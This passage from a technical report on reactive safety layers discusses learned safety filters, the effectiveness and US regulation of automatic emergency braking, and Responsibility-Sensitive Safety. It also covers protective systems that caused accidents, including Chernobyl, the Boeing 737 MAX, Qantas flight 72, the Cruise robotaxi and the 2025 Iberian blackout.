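This "soft guarantee" is weaker than it may sound. It limits only the average rate of errors, so a serious error is still possible at any moment. The method also measures errors by comparing the network's estimates with its own later estimates, not with actual collisions. If the network consistently fails to recognize an obstacle, the two estimates may agree until the car hits it.

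In a harder simulation, where a car had to reach a series of goals, the unprotected controller spent 287 of every 1,000 steps in states that the network classified as unsafe. A learned layer with a fixed threshold reduced this to 140, but the average number of goals reached fell from 5.92 to 1.16. The self-adjusting layer, at its strictest setting, reduced the unsafe steps to 20 and the average number of goals reached to 0.80.

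Statistical guarantees may also fail when someone changes the controller. Standard conformal methods, which set an error margin from past data, assume that new situations resemble those in the data, but the controller helps determine which situations arise. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the same fixed margin covered the model's errors from 0.3 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the controller. The researchers also withdrew an earlier claim of zero violations on one test after a corrected evaluation found violations on about 14 percent of steps. With such a filter, engineers may have to redo the safety case whenever they retrain the controller.

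The best argument for learned filters is that they can protect against many more dangers than hand-derived ones. Without a learned filter, the bag of candy would have had no protection against spills. Suppose a hand-derived filter covers 40 of 100 dangerous situations and never fails in them, while a learned one covers 90 and fails in 5 percent of those. The learned filter would prevent harm in about 85 situations and the hand-derived one in 40, although only the hand-derived one has a strict guarantee.

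A learned filter can also help outside the recoverable set, where no command satisfies the barrier condition. *FAITH* (2026) describes a filter for a humanoid that chooses the action with the least predicted harm when it finds no safe one, for example when someone pushes the robot so hard that it cannot avoid hitting something. The demonstrations on a real robot did not measure how much harm this prevents, but it is clearly better than a filter that provides no action in such a state.

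The defense depends on how often the learned filter fails in practice, and current results are mixed. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters that take their safety rules from written instructions. The filters reduced collisions, but the versions that relied on camera images still allowed frequent collisions in two of the tasks. Where a good formula exists, a filter based on it may also be safer. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) studies cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. In one comparison, a robust barrier-function filter kept more runs safe than a statistically calibrated filter, though it took longer to compute.

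Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees appropriate where uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum. They are more skeptical about using them for cars, because a type of crash can be too rare to noticeably affect the statistics and still happen every time the conditions for it arise. This seems right, but engineers can sometimes combine a probabilistic safeguard with a stricter one. The candy robot could use a learned filter against spills and, beneath it, hand-derived limits on the speed and torque of its joints. An error by the learned filter might then spill some candy, but it could not override the limits.

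## Automatic emergency braking under human and automated drivers

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not done enough to prevent it. Automakers now fit it to nearly all new passenger vehicles in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. Police have recorded millions of crashes involving cars with and without AEB, so there is far more evidence about it than about the filters on humanoids and robot arms. AEB uses the car's existing brakes, so the difficult part is premise 2, that the layer senses what matters accurately and in time.

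### From radar to brakes

A typical system uses a radar and a camera. The radar measures how far away objects are and how fast the gap is closing, and the camera helps identify them and work out which lane they are in. Software matches detections from one moment to the next so that a single stray echo does not count as an obstacle. It then picks out the most important object, usually the vehicle ahead.

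The system then calculates the time to collision. The European crash-test program Euro NCAP defines this as the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their current speeds, according to *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021). A car traveling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a stationary truck, has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

*Implementing an Autonomous Emergency Braking with Simulink using two Radar Sensors* (2019) describes a common sequence of responses. The controller compares the time to collision with the time the car would need to stop at several levels of braking. As the time to collision falls, the controller warns the driver, then brakes partially in two steps, then brakes fully. In the simulations for *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019), partial braking slowed the car at 4 m/s² and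 full braking at 9 m/s².

Designers add conditions that delay or prevent automatic braking. The system in *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) does not brake until the last moment when braking could still prevent the crash. It also does not brake if the car is accelerating by more than a set amount, and its full emergency braking takes into account whether there is still time to steer clear. One of the simulated systems for protecting cyclists brakes fully only when neither the car nor the cyclist could still swerve out of the way.

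Production cars behave much as these designs suggest. *Will it stop?* (2026) compares AEB with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead during ordinary driving. Cruise control braked gently at first, and the time at which it started varied widely, occasionally exceeding 3.6 seconds before the predicted collision. AEB acted late and went quickly from its first response to hard braking.

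### Why high speed makes the timing harder

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). It has to start braking when the time to collision equals that distance divided by *v*, which is *v*/(2*a*), so doubling the speed doubles the warning it needs. The time needed to swerve doesn't depend on forward speed. Moving sideways a distance *y* at an acceleration *s* takes √(2*y*/*s*), so a swerve of 2 m at 5 m/s² takes 0.9 seconds.

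The table assumes that the obstacle is stationary, the vehicle brakes at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity (0.8 g), and there are no delays. The last column gives the impact speed if the system waits to brake until the driver can no longer avoid the obstacle by swerving.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Latest time to brake | Latest time to swerve | Impact speed after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
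| 30 mph | 11 m | 0.9 s | 0.9 s | 0 |
| 45 mph | 26 m | 1.3 s | 0.9 s | 25 mph |
| 62 mph | 49 m | 1.8 s | 0.9 s | 44 mph |
| 90 mph | 103 m | 2.6 s | 0.9 s | 73 mph |

At 30 mph, the system can wait until the driver can no longer steer clear of an obstacle and still stop in time. At 90 mph, it has to brake 1.7 seconds before that point to stop in time. But drivers often come up behind a slower vehicle and pull out late to pass it, so braking that early would cause many nuisance activations. If the system waits at 90 mph, the car hits the obstacle at 73 mph, with about two-thirds of its original kinetic energy. At 45 mph, late braking still removes about 70 percent of the energy.

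*Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) presents a model that calculates whether a driver could still avoid the vehicle ahead comfortably, first by braking and then by steering. An automatic braking system could use such a model to delay braking, but it would still have to infer what the driver intends to do.

*A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites estimates that an automated system traveling at 120 km/h takes about 0.17 seconds to sense that it should brake, while a human driver takes about 0.7 seconds to sense the need and respond. The car travels 6 m during the automated system's delay and 23 m during the human's. This 17 m advantage is large, but still much shorter than the stopping distance at high speed.

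A slippery road matters more. On ice that allows only 0.2 g, a car at 45 mph needs 103 m to stop, the same distance as a car at 90 mph on a dry road, and has to start braking 5.1 seconds before impact. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) gives 2 seconds as the usual threshold for activating AEB. Ignoring delays, this is enough to stop from about 70 mph on the dry road but only 18 mph on the ice. The paper describes a method that raises the threshold when the road has less grip, but the car then has to estimate the grip before it brakes.

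Any threshold must also balance missed obstacles against false alarms. *Vision Zero* (2019), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, explains that a sudden stop is frightening and may cause a rear-end crash. Developers therefore tune AEB to have extremely few false alarms, which makes it miss more real obstacles. The paper proposes braking earlier and more gently, so that a false alarm does less harm and the system can react to more objects that it detects with low confidence. The difference between sudden and gentle braking resembles that between a switching layer and a safety filter. Drivers might still dislike a car that often slowed down for no visible reason.

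### Crashes with and without AEB

The largest comparison comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which automakers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states and found that AEB reduced collisions with the vehicle ahead by 49 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 48 to 50 percent).

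Police reports do not show how far each car has driven without crashing. PARTS therefore used cars that someone else had hit from behind as a measure of how much cars with and without AEB are on the road, since a car's own AEB should have little effect on whether another driver hits it:

| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
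| Without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The first ratio is 58 percent lower than the second. Newer cars also have fewer crashes for other reasons. After PARTS adjusted for model year, driver age, weather and other factors, the reduction was 49 percent.

The method would overstate the benefit if sudden automatic braking caused more cars to be hit from behind. But even if AEB made this 5 percent more likely, the reduction in crashes with the vehicle ahead would still be about 46 percent. Every car with AEB in the study also had a collision warning. Some drivers probably braked because of the warning, so the 49 percent reduction reflects the combined effect of the warning and AEB. The data also do not show whether AEB was switched on at the time of a crash. If some drivers had turned it off, the benefit of a working system may be larger.

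In *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), PARTS found a larger reduction of 55.3 percent in crashes with moderate or worse injuries. This makes sense because a car that brakes too late to avoid a crash still hits at a lower speed. The reduction across crashes of all severities rose from 46 percent for model years 2015–2017 to 52 percent for 2021–2023. PARTS's summary, *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, gives a reduction of up to 60 percent in rear-end injury crashes, with the newest models doing best.

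PARTS also cites insurance studies in which some driver-assistance features reduced the frequency of bodily injury liability claims by up to 24 percent. This figure would be expected to be smaller than the reduction in crashes that AEB targets, because the claims also cover crashes it was never designed to prevent.

The benefit for pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles is much smaller. PARTS estimated that pedestrian AEB reduced crashes with them by 9 percent, with a confidence interval of 3 to 14 percent. The raw counts suggest a 26 percent reduction, so the adjustments removed about two-thirds of the apparent benefit, and the result depends heavily on whether those adjustments are right. For fatal or serious injuries, the later study estimated a 10 percent reduction, but there were too few crashes to distinguish it from no effect.

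The system has less time to react to pedestrians. Someone who steps out from behind a parked car and walks at 1.5 m/s reaches a point 1.5 m into the road in one second. If an approaching car is one second away from that point when the person steps out, it can stop before reaching it only if it is traveling at 35 mph or less, even with instant detection and braking at 0.8 g. A pedestrian is also a smaller target than a car and can change direction suddenly.

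Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in 2022 that pedestrian AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27 percent overall but had no detectable effect on unlit roads at night. PARTS did not find that the effect on pedestrian crashes varied with lighting, but it may have had too few cases to detect a difference. The PARTS figure for pedestrian crashes also includes cyclists and scooter riders, whom some of the systems may not have been designed to detect, which might partly explain why it is lower than Cicchino's. For rear-end crashes, PARTS found that AEB worked less well in the dark, on wet roads, on curves, at intersections, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck.

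PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) finds that cars with AEB make up an unusually large share of rear-end crashes among older drivers, on curves and on wintry roads. The study does not measure effectiveness directly, but the results for curves and wintry roads are what we would expect from the sensing and timing problems. On a curve, the object straight ahead may not be in the car's path, and on snow the car needs to start braking much earlier.

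### Track tests and false alarms

Engineers can measure whether a car stops in a track test instead of waiting for crashes to happen. In an IIHS test where cars approach a stationary target at 70 km/h (43 mph), the share that avoided it in every run rose from 10 percent for model year 2023 to 56 percent for 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) cites this as evidence that the technology is improving quickly.

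The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, drew the opposite conclusion from NHTSA's own tests. At 40 mph and above, fewer than half of the vehicles got through every run without hitting the vehicle ahead. In the pedestrian tests, cars failed more than a quarter of the runs even at 10 mph, and none passed every run at 40 mph in the dark. NHTSA replied that one car tested in 2023, priced below the market average, avoided contact in all but three of the test conditions, and in those three it hit the target at about 5 km/h or less.

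A car can pass such tests and still brake when nothing is in the way. *Advanced Driver Assistance System (ADAS) Performance Variability with Partial Overlap Targets* explains that a stationary car at the side of the road is especially difficult because the system cannot reliably tell it from harmless roadside structures. Braking for every such object causes nuisance activations, but if the system ignores them, it may hit a car that sticks out into the lane. The decision is harder at high speed because the system has to make it from further away. The Autopian quotes a comment to NHTSA in which Bosch, a major supplier, said that above about 75 km/h (47 mph) it had trouble combining data from several sensors consistently and in time to brake.

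NHTSA has opened several investigations into unexpected braking, and manufacturers have recalled vehicles because it could cause rear-end crashes. Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* reports on an investigation covering about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia trucks, after 18 complaints that they had braked without an obstacle. In 2024 the agency widened another investigation, into Honda Accords and CR-Vs, to about three million vehicles. The Freightliner complaints amount to about one per 14,000 trucks, but drivers do not report every incident, so the true rate cannot be calculated from complaints. Nobody has a good estimate of how often AEB brakes unnecessarily or how many crashes this causes, which makes it hard to say how much more sensitive the systems should be.

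### The US rule and the voluntary commitment

In 2016, 20 automakers promised IIHS and NHTSA that they would fit AEB to at least 95 percent of their light vehicles. They met the goal for most vehicles several years ago, and in December 2026 IIHS announced that they had also met the final goal, which covers vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The required performance is modest. A system qualifies if it slows the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car that approaches an obstacle at 25 mph and hits it at 15 mph can therefore qualify, although many current models do much better.

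Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, is far stricter. The car must avoid touching the target in every test run. The tests with vehicles go up to 62 mph, and the tests with pedestrian dummies take place in both daylight and darkness. AEB must also operate at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, but the car does not have to avoid contact at 90 mph. The car must warn the driver if a fault or a blocked sensor prevents the system from meeting the standard, and this requirement directly supports premise 2. Carmakers may not install a control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off.

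Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA refused, estimating that this would cause an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, 3 serious injuries and one death among pedestrians each year. A pedestrian hit at less than 5 mph still has a 75 percent chance of a minor injury.

The main dispute is whether forbidding all contact will cause more false alarms. The carmakers argue it will, because systems will have to brake earlier, on less certain evidence. The Alliance calculated that in one test, where a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction, the car has to respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than the driver behind could react. NHTSA called the predicted increase speculative and assumed in its analysis that false alarms would stay at their current rate.

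The timing calculations partly support the carmakers. At 62 mph the car has to start braking 0.9 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve, so it will sometimes brake for drivers who intend to pass unless it can recognize their intention. NHTSA's assumption of no increase therefore seems optimistic. But the agency estimates that the rule's benefits are 17 to 21 times its costs, so false alarms would have to become very harmful to outweigh the benefits. 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* describes the standard's two tests for false alarms. In one the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other it passes between two vehicles. Two tests are too few to establish that false alarms are rare on real roads, and NHTSA plans to deal with those the tests miss through investigations and recalls.

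On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date for its automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031 for major automakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false alarms and on whether the standard is achievable.

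Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a road-safety group, calls the delay unnecessary, noting that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of automated vehicles, which depend on automatic braking. The 90 percent figure is weak evidence that carmakers could meet the standard by 2029, because a system can satisfy the 2016 commitment and fall far short of the rule. Most new cars would still have AEB during a delay, but two more years' worth of them would have current systems instead of compliant ones for as long as people drive them.

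The proposal is not final, and the standard in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still has the 2029 date. A court challenge to the rule was on hold in spring 2026 while the government prepared its changes, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an article by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

### AEB beneath driving software

Whether factory AEB stays active beneath driving software depends on the vehicle. In ordinary cars with adaptive cruise control, AEB normally remains available if the cruise control brakes too little. Developers who add their own driving software to a production car face a harder choice about keeping AEB active, because the two systems may send conflicting commands to the same brakes. In the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber had set Volvo's AEB to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving.

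A more capable controller can remove the safety layer by replacing the part that contains it. Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from comma.ai, can take over steering and speed control in many production cars. On some models, the unit that runs the factory cruise control also runs AEB. If the user lets openpilot control the speed instead, the program silences that unit and displays a warning that this disables AEB.

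Robotaxi developers usually build their own collision-avoidance channel, which runs from sensors to brakes alongside the main driving software. Waymo's safety report describes independent systems that scan the road immediately ahead of and behind the vehicle and slow or stop it if the main system fails to detect or respond to an object. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a separate collision-avoidance system that checks the sensor data for obstacles along the main software's planned path.

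Such a channel can receive the planned path from the driving software, whereas AEB in a car with a human driver has to predict whether the driver is about to swerve. The channel can brake early if the planned path runs into a parked truck, and it does not need to brake if the path passes the truck with enough room. Using the planned path could prevent many of the nuisance activations that make high-speed AEB difficult.

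However, a human driver and AEB usually fail for different reasons. A driver looking at a phone may miss an obstacle that the radar can still detect. Driving software does not get distracted, so many of the crashes that AEB prevents today would not arise. The remaining crashes are more likely to involve objects that are hard to detect, and AEB may miss those too if its sensors are similar to the software's. The 49 percent reduction with human drivers is therefore a poor guide to how many crashes the same system would prevent with an automated driver.

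### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

AEB also permits some situations from which it cannot recover. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s (67 mph), 10 m apart. The gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite and AEB does not brake, even though the rear car is already outside the recoverable set. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car brakes equally hard half a second later, the rear car needs a gap of 15 m to avoid a crash. With only 10 m, it hits the front car at a relative speed of 4 m/s.

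Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules meant to keep an automated car out of such situations. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye published it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a car following another, it requires a minimum gap of

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind and *v*₂ that of the car in front. The response time is *ρ*, and *a* is the most the car behind might accelerate before it responds. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*₁, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most *b*₂. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the car in front covers while stopping.

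For two cars at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 6 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² in front, the terms are:

- distance before responding: 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 15.25 m
- braking distance of the car behind: 31² / (2 × 6) = 80.1 m
- stopping distance of the car in front: 30² / (2 × 8) = 56.25 m

The minimum gap is 15.25 + 80.1 − 56.25 = 39 m, or 1.3 seconds of driving. If the gap shrinks below this, for example when another car cuts in, the following car has to respond within *ρ* and brake at *b*₁ or harder until the gap is long enough again. Similar rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places where something might be hidden. The planner may do anything the rules allow, so RSS can work as a reactive safety layer beneath a learned planner whose decisions nobody has verified.

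The guarantee depends on the chosen numbers. If the car behind can count on braking at only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, the gap doubles to 79 m, and longer gaps reduce how much traffic a road can carry. If the car in front hits a wall and stops instantly, the car behind needs 95 m. RSS does not cover this case, because it assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than *b*₂. It also guarantees only that the automated car will not cause a crash through its own improper behavior, so another driver may still run into it.

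RSS takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given, so it does not establish premise 2. In the example, if the sensors overestimate the speed of the car in front by 2 m/s, the calculated gap is almost 8 m too short. If they miss the car, RSS calculates no gap for it. Mobileye tries to reduce the risk of such errors with two separate sensing systems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each of which has to detect everything the vehicle needs to avoid.

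## Protective systems that caused the accident

Premise 3 of the six-premise argument is that the layer's command prevails and has the intended physical effect. A car that brakes needlessly for a steel plate in the road usually does little damage, but some protective systems can destroy the machine if they act wrongly. In each case below, the protective system's action made matters worse.

| What went wrong | Case |
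|---|---|
| The action had the wrong physical effect | Chernobyl reactor, 1986 |
| A sensor reading was false | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019; Qantas flight 72, 2008 |
| The software misjudged the situation | Cruise robotaxi, 2023 |
| Devices protected their own equipment at the expense of the whole system | Blackout in Spain and Portugal, 2025 |

A protective action should not itself cause harm, even when the layer triggers by mistake. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked avoiding such harm above preventing collisions. Stopping a floor robot is harmless almost everywhere, but pushing an airliner's nose down is harmless only if the nose really is too high.

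### A shutdown that raised the power

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded seconds after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The button sent control rods into the core. The rods absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, so inserting them should slow it.

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design cooled by water. Water absorbs some neutrons, and graphite absorbs far fewer. The designers hung a 4.5-meter length of graphite, the displacer, below the absorbing part of each rod to keep water from filling the space the absorber left when operators raised the rod. This gave the rods more control over the reaction, because raising one replaced the absorber with graphite instead of water.

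The core was 7 meters high. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite displacer sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the absorber entered at the top and slowed the reaction there, but the displacer pushed water out of the bottom and sped up the reaction there. The rods moved at about 0.4 meters per second, so this lasted about three seconds.

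Normally the absorber's effect at the top of the core outweighed the opposite effect at the bottom. *A simplified analysis of the Chernobyl accident* (Mercier, Yang and colleagues, 2021) simulated a small section of the core and found that the first part of the rods' movement reduced the multiplication factor, which measures how fast the chain reaction grows, by about 0.3 percent. When the upper half was filled with xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, the same movement increased the factor by 0.4 percent. The xenon had already suppressed the reaction at the top, so the absorber had little further effect there.

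The reactor was in a similar state that night. Its operators were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps for a short time after losing its steam supply. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency that is usually called INSAG-7, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:28 | Power unexpectedly falls from about 500 MW to 30 MW, and operators raise more rods to restore it |
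| 01:03 | Power settles at 200 MW |
| 01:23:04 | The test begins, and four of the eight main pumps start to slow down |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Power passes 530 MW and sets off alarms |
| 01:23:49 | Instruments indicate a burst fuel channel |
| 01:24 | The operating log records severe shocks and says the rods have stopped before reaching the bottom |

The rods needed 18 seconds to reach the bottom, twice as long as it took for the first channel to burst. According to a later calculation, the rods still in the core were equivalent to about eight fully inserted ones, although the rules required at least 15. Nearly all the others were fully raised, so their displacers pushed out water at the same time. The operators had no direct display of the equivalent number of inserted rods. They thought the minimum was there to help keep the power evenly distributed,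 and nobody had told them that going below it could turn a shutdown into a power surge.

Engineers had discovered the effect in late 1983, while starting up an RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl reactor itself. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and proposed that operators fully raise no more than 150 of the 211 rods, but the plants never adopted the limit. A Soviet commission later found that even this limit would have allowed some dangerous rod positions. According to the IAEA, many of those involved believed the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

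Nuclear Engineering International describes a rival view, in which the runaway began when the cooling water boiled. In an RBMK, steam absorbs fewer neutrons than the water it replaces, so boiling speeds up the reaction, which causes more boiling. The water entering the core was only about 3°C below its boiling point, and the slowing pumps had reduced the flow by 10 to 15 percent.

The Soviet commission rejected boiling as the trigger because power had not risen during the 36 seconds between the start of the test and the shutdown. Soviet and American calculations also found that the extra steam had little effect during that time. However, three detailed Soviet simulations of the shutdown produced surges ranging from 3.5 to about 80 times the initial power, and none reproduced the alarms that came three seconds into the shutdown. The institute that designed the reactor and Anatoly Dyatlov,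 the plant's former deputy chief engineer, both had an interest in who was blamed. The institute concluded that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel, while Dyatlov argued in Nuclear Engineering International that pressing the shutdown button would have caused the explosion even if nobody had run the test.

The explanations are compatible, since the rods could have started a surge that boiling then made much larger, and the timing makes this the more likely account. The IAEA's advisers say that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but that inserting the rods was "probably a decisive contributory factor". In 1986 they largely accepted a Soviet account that blamed the operators. In 1992 they put more of the blame on the design, though they still criticized the operators for changing the test on the spot. They argued that it does not matter much whether the rods were the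 final trigger, because a shutdown system that could have caused the accident was unacceptable either way.

Engineers then fitted the remaining RBMKs with rods that leave no water at the bottom of the channel and are fully inserted in 12 seconds. They also added 24 separate rods that are fully inserted in less than 2.5 seconds. Extra fixed absorbers and more highly enriched fuel reduced the effect of boiling.

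### False readings on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was a program that pushed the aircraft's nose down when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. To do this, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the large adjustable surface on the tail. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

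Boeing first limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. During development it found that MCAS needed to move the stabilizer farther at low speed, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer could move a little less than 5 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could take it from neutral to about its limit.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer for up to about nine seconds. The pilot could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS activated again. Each correction therefore allowed another activation, and the 2.5-degree limit did not restrict the total movement. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down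 trim. Boeing had disabled this for MCAS because a pilot approaching a stall would probably be pulling back.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The sensor had not been properly calibrated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo each activation. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

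Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian accident investigators' *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (EAIB, 2022) describes four nose-down movements that the crew did not command. Boeing had already told airlines how to respond to such movements, and the crew cut off electric power to the stabilizer. But at high speed they could not turn the wheel that moves it manually. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more before the crash.

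KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the faulty sensor was the only one supplying MCAS, and that nobody had told crews the system existed. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the design passed certification after Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to an unwanted activation and therefore classified the hazard as "major" instead of "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That classification allowed a single sensor, and because of it Boeing also did not test the full 2.5 degrees of movement.

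The committee also criticized the airline's maintenance and the pilots. The Ethiopian report attributes the crash almost entirely to MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected in December 2022 that the report included too little about human performance, and a month later NTSB (2023) announced further concerns about several findings. The pilots' actions matter for preventing other crashes, but a protective system that is safe only when startled pilots respond correctly does not meet the do-no-harm requirement.

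Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere. According to Boeing, the revised MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter with the control column. Boeing also updated its manuals and pilot training.

People disagree about whether MCAS was a protective system. News reports often called it an anti-stall system, while Boeing maintained that it only made the MAX handle like earlier 737s. Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610*, a page written for pilots, also interprets it as an electronic imitation of the older aircraft's behavior near a stall. The European regulator supported this reading in January 2021, when it said its flight tests had shown that the MAX was stable without MCAS. So "handling aid" seems the better description. The case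 is still relevant because MCAS was structured like a reactive safety layer, in which a sensor reading led directly to a movement that overrode the pilots.

### Three sensors on Qantas flight 72

More sensors do not always prevent this kind of failure. The Airbus A330 has three units that measure angle of attack, and its flight computers compare their readings before using the result to prevent a stall. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one unit began to send brief false readings, or spikes. About two minutes later, the computers pitched the aircraft down to 8.4 degrees below horizontal.

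The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how the spikes got through. The computers normally averaged the readings from the first two units. If either reading differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike or a lasting error, but not for a second spike that arrived 1.2 seconds after the first.

The command lasted less than two seconds, during which the captain's control stick had no effect. The movement threw people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew landed at the nearest suitable airport.

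Airbus's reviews, simulations and tests missed the flaw because they did not fully cover frequent spikes from one unit. The flaw had caused a pitch-down only this once in more than 28 million flight hours. Certification rules allow that rate for an event of this severity, but Airbus redesigned the calculation anyway.

### A robotaxi that should have stayed still

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the pedestrian and stopped with them underneath. It then pulled over toward the curb, dragging them about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph and causing further serious injuries.

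After a minor collision, pulling over is often safer than staying in a traffic lane. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over. The car's steering and brakes worked, and it carried out the response correctly. The mistake was assuming that the space under and around the car was clear enough to move.

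California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to install software that keeps them still after this kind of crash. A person looking at the scene would have known not to move the car, but a small layer with a few collision sensors can't make that judgment. The safer default after an unclear collision is therefore to stay still, even if this blocks a lane.

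### Disconnections that spread through a power grid

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity. Unlike the other accidents, this one involved many separate protective devices, and most of them may have worked as their owners intended.

High voltage can damage a power plant, so plants have devices that disconnect them from the grid when the voltage exceeds a limit. Disconnecting one plant normally has little effect on the rest of the grid. But many plants help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When such a plant disconnects, the voltage rises at other plants, which may then disconnect too.

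The first large losses that afternoon were:

- 12:32:57: 355 MW in the province of Granada
- 12:33:16: 727 MW in Badajoz
- 12:33:17: 928 MW across five provinces

These disconnections totaled about 2,000 MW, or 8 percent of Spain's demand, within 20 seconds. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the 400-kilovolt grid was at 435.4 kilovolts when one of the Badajoz disconnections occurred. By 12:33:19 the peninsula had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe's grid, and two seconds later the power lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

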